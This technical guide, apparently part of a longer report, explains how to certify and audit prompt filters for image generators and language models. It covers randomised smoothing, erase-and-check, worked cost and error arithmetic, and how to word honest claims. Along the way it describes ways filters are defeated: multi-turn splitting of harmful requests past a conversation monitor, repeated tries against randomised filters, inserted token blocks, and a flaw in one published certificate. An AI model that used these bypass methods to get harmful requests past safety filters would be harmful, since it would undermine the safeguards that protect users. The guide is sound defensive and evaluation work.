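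Searches of arXiv and the web on 6 December 2026 found no certificate tested on an image generator's prompt filter. The closest result was the text-image filter of Delattre and colleagues. Mansi and colleagues reviewed certificates including randomised smoothing and erase-and-check, and wrote in September 2026 that nobody had applied them to text-to-image generation.

### The procedure

1. Name the attack types, and define what counts as the prompt. In a chat-style image service, a user can spread a request over several messages that each look harmless. Pratap and colleagues split harmful requests to language models over four turns. One model that had refused all 100 single-message attacks gave in 75.7% of the time, even with a monitor reading the conversation. A certificate for the latest message alone does not cover this attack.

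2. Choose a distance that counts what the attacker changes, such as characters, words or tokens. If the service wraps the user's text in a fixed template, only the user's part needs to count. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, use this for language models. They mask only the user's words and keep the template visible in every copy.

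3. Choose a certificate from the table, and calculate the best result it could give before running it. Under a majority rule with 99.9% confidence, a sample of fewer than ten copies cannot certify anything, even if the filter flags all of them. Certifying one replaced word in a 20-word prompt with four words kept takes at least 20 copies. Pratap and colleagues make this kind of arithmetic an early step in their audit of language-model defences.

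4. Measure the base filter on forbidden and harmless prompts that played no part in training it or setting its threshold. Kezins and colleagues lowered the threshold of their BERT filter to 0.13, which caught all 100 toxic texts in a test set but still missed some in the larger collection behind their certified regions. The harmless set should include prompts that resemble forbidden ones.

5. Compute certified accuracy on the forbidden prompts at each budget, separately for each category of content. An abstention counts as a failure unless the deployed filter blocks on abstention. For erase-and-check, whose certified figure does not depend on the budget, the operator should report false alarms and computing time at each budget instead.

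6. Attack the filter inside and outside the budget. If a certificate is exact, one success inside the budget reveals an error in the proof, the code or the test. Attacks outside the budget show how quickly protection weakens.

7. Write the claim, including the attack types that it leaves out.

The attack test by Delattre and colleagues reached about 74% at the certified budget. Tripling the image budget beyond that level raised the figure to 77%, and allowing four extra tokens raised it to 90%. If these figures are shares of "safe" votes, they are below the 99.995% that an attacker needs. However, the attack estimated each share from 1,000 copies, too few to tell whether a share has passed 99.995%.

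#### Checking the certificate on a toy filter

Attack tests can miss a mathematical error in a certificate, so it helps to try the certificate on a filter small enough to check by hand. Cheng and colleagues' certificate fails this check.

The algorithm certifies a prompt against R replaced words if the vote margin exceeds 1 − 2ρ, where ρ is the chance that a masked copy hides all R changes. The masking argument requires a margin above 2(1 − ρ), which is larger by 1.

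Suppose a five-word prompt contains "blood" and "gore", each copy keeps two words, and the base filter flags any copy that contains either word. It flags seven of the ten possible copies, a margin of 0.4, so the majority vote blocks the prompt. For one replaced word, ρ is 0.6 and the algorithm requires only a margin above −0.2, so it certifies the prompt. But if an attacker replaces "gore", the base filter flags only four of the ten copies, and the prompt passes the vote even though it still contains "blood".

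### A hypothetical service

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 prompts a day, of which 1% are harmful. It uses erase-and-check to guard against one inserted block of up to 20 tokens. The base filter flags 90% of forbidden test requests, so the certified accuracy is also 90%. The full procedure wrongly blocks 2% of harmless prompts. Of the 10,000 harmful prompts, 7,000 are plain requests, 1,000 are plain requests with a block of text inserted, and 2,000 use other wording.

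| Prompts per day | Calculation | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts blocked | 2% of 990,000 | 19,800 |
| Plain requests blocked | 90% of 7,000 | 6,300 |
| Requests with an inserted block, blocked | 90% of 1,000 | 900 |
| Plain or padded requests that the guarantee misses | 10% of 8,000 | 800 |
| Reworded requests, with no guarantee | all | 2,000 |

The guarantee covers 7,200 of the 10,000 harmful prompts if the day's requests resemble the test set. Even without a certificate, the base filter would have caught the 6,300 plain requests, so the certificate adds at most 900 blocked prompts a day. The filter may also catch some of the other 2,800, but estimating how many requires a test.

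Even with a false alarm rate of 2%, most blocked prompts are harmless, because harmless prompts outnumber harmful ones 99 to 1. If the filter blocked none of the 2,000 reworded requests, 73% of all blocked prompts would be harmless. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.5% would let through 14,850 more harmless prompts a day.

The two percentages are also estimates, and their precision depends on the size of the test sets. If the base filter flagged 900 of 1,000 forbidden requests, the true rate could be as low as about 88% at 95% confidence. If the procedure blocked 20 of 1,000 harmless prompts, the true false alarm rate could be as high as 2.9%, or nearly 29,000 refusals a day. Harmless prompts are easy to collect, so the operator can narrow that range by testing more of them. With 200 false alarms among 10,000 prompts, the upper limit is about 2.2%.

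The amount of computing needed depends mostly on where the attacker may add text. The next table shows how many A100 graphics processors the service would need if every prompt had 31 tokens. It is based on 3 milliseconds per check, the time implied by the DistilBERT timings in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023).

| Added text covered | Checks per prompt | Seconds per prompt | Processors needed |
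|---|---|---|---|
| none (base filter alone) | 1 | 0.003 | under 1 |
| up to 20 tokens at the end | 21 | 0.06 | 1 |
| one block of up to 20 tokens, anywhere | 431 | 1.3 | 15 |
| up to 3 scattered tokens | 4,992 | 15 | 173 |

The hypothetical service uses the third row. The processor counts assume even traffic, so a real service would need more processors for busy hours. The last row is also too low for real traffic, which includes much longer prompts. Stopping at the first flagged text saves little computation, because a harmless prompt must go through every check to pass.

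### Repeated tries

An exact certificate holds for all tries at once, but a filter that draws fresh randomness for each request can give different answers to the same prompt. If it misses a prompt with probability m each time, independently, the chance of at least one miss in N tries is

1 − (1 − m)^N.

With m = 1%, this is 10% after 10 tries, 63% after 100 and 95% after 300.

In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023), Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues call this the "Nag Factor", after children who keep asking until a parent gives in. They tested it on an image classifier protected by Gaussian smoothing. When the classifier drew new noise for each try, the share of images it classified correctly every time fell as the number of tries grew. Repeated tries didn't help the attacker when the classifier reused the same noise.

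Erase-and-check has the same weakness if its base filter is random. Kumar and colleagues measured the 92% detection rate of their Llama 2 filter over 60,000 samples to average out the model's internal randomness. That average could mean the filter always misses the same 8% of harmful requests, or that it misses each one 8% of the time. In the second case, someone who sent the same unaltered request to the base filter ten times would have a 57% chance of getting it through at least once. Their DistilBERT filter is deterministic, so it does not have this problem.

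The operator has several remedies:

- Run every possible copy instead of a sample, where prompts are short enough.
- Fix the randomness for each prompt, for example by computing the random seed from the prompt's text and a secret key. Sending the same prompt again then gives the same answer. But adding a comma produces a new seed and another chance, so the operator should first standardise spacing, capitals and punctuation. Even then, 100 different rewordings still get 100 draws.
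- Use one fixed set of random choices for all prompts, as Lucas and colleagues did. A new wording then no longer brings new noise, though an attacker who learns the choices can search for a prompt that defeats them.
- Certify with a safety gap. If the guaranteed share of flagged copies exceeds the threshold by g, a vote of n copies misses with probability at most exp(−2ng²). With g = 0.1 and n = 1,000, this is about two in a billion per try, or at most 0.2% over a million tries.
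- Limit the number of tries, for example by suspending accounts after repeated refusals.

Fixing the randomness can weaken some defences. Lucas and colleagues also tested DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and then removes it. Under a strong attack, DiffPure classified 88% of images correctly with fresh noise but 67% with fixed noise. With smoothing, the two versions performed almost equally well once the vote used about five copies. An operator who fixes the randomness should rerun the attack tests on the fixed version.

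### Wording the claim

A misleading claim for the hypothetical service might read:

> Our prompt filter is certified robust and is mathematically guaranteed to stop 90% of attacks.

The 90% is the share of forbidden test requests that the base filter recognises, not the share of attacks that fail. The claim also does not name a kind of attack or a limit. A correct claim for the same filter would be:

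> Version 3.1 of our filter flagged 900 of 1,000 English-language requests for sexual or violent pictures that we had not used to build it. If someone inserts one block of up to 20 tokens, set off by spaces, anywhere in one of those 900 requests and changes nothing else, the filter will still block it, whatever the tokens are and however often the person tries. This guarantee does not cover misspelled or replaced words, rewritten requests, text added in several places, or the 100 requests that the filter missed. In a separate test of 10,000 harmless prompts, including 1,000 that we chose because they resemble forbidden ones, the filter wrongly blocked 200. The live service runs the certified procedure on the same text that the image generator receives.

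The phrase "however often" is justified only if the base filter is deterministic. With a sampled vote, the claim would also have to state the certificate's confidence level, a limit on the chance of a miss per try, and whether the service keeps its randomness fixed across tries.

The claim applies to 900 known requests. When extended to requests in general, it becomes a statistical estimate for prompts like those in the test set, with a lower limit of about 88%.

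### Signs of an overstated certificate

- The claim names no distance. "Certified robust" has no meaning without the kind of change and the limit.

- The distance is narrower than the stated threat. Cheng and colleagues describe an attacker who may substitute, insert or delete tokens, but their distance compares the two prompts position by position. One inserted token shifts everything after it, so the guarantee can only be about substitutions.

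- Nobody has compared the radius with real rewordings. An embedding radius of 0.15 may sound substantial, but it is worth little if a typical rewording moves the prompt's vector by 3.

- There is no false alarm rate, or the harmless test prompts were all easy. A filter that blocks everything has perfect certified accuracy on forbidden prompts.

- The certified filter is not the deployed one. An operator might certify the full erase-and-check procedure and then deploy RandEC, the faster version without a guarantee. The same problem arises if the operator certifies a vote over noisy copies but deploys a single run of the base filter, or replaces the text encoder after certification.

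- The claim uses "deterministic" or "guaranteed" for a sampled result. The abstract by Cheng and colleagues promises "a deterministic certificate of safety", but their algorithm estimates the vote from random samples, typically with a 0.1% chance of error.

- The proof assumes something about the attack that the attacker can avoid. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) gives a certificate for SmoothLLM, a defence that randomly changes characters in several copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote on the language model's responses. The certificate assumes that changing at least k characters of the attacker's added text will usually break the attack. A role-play story still makes sense with a few typos. When Pratap and colleagues tested SmoothLLM on such prompts, the success rate against one model rose from 24% without the defence to 38% with it.
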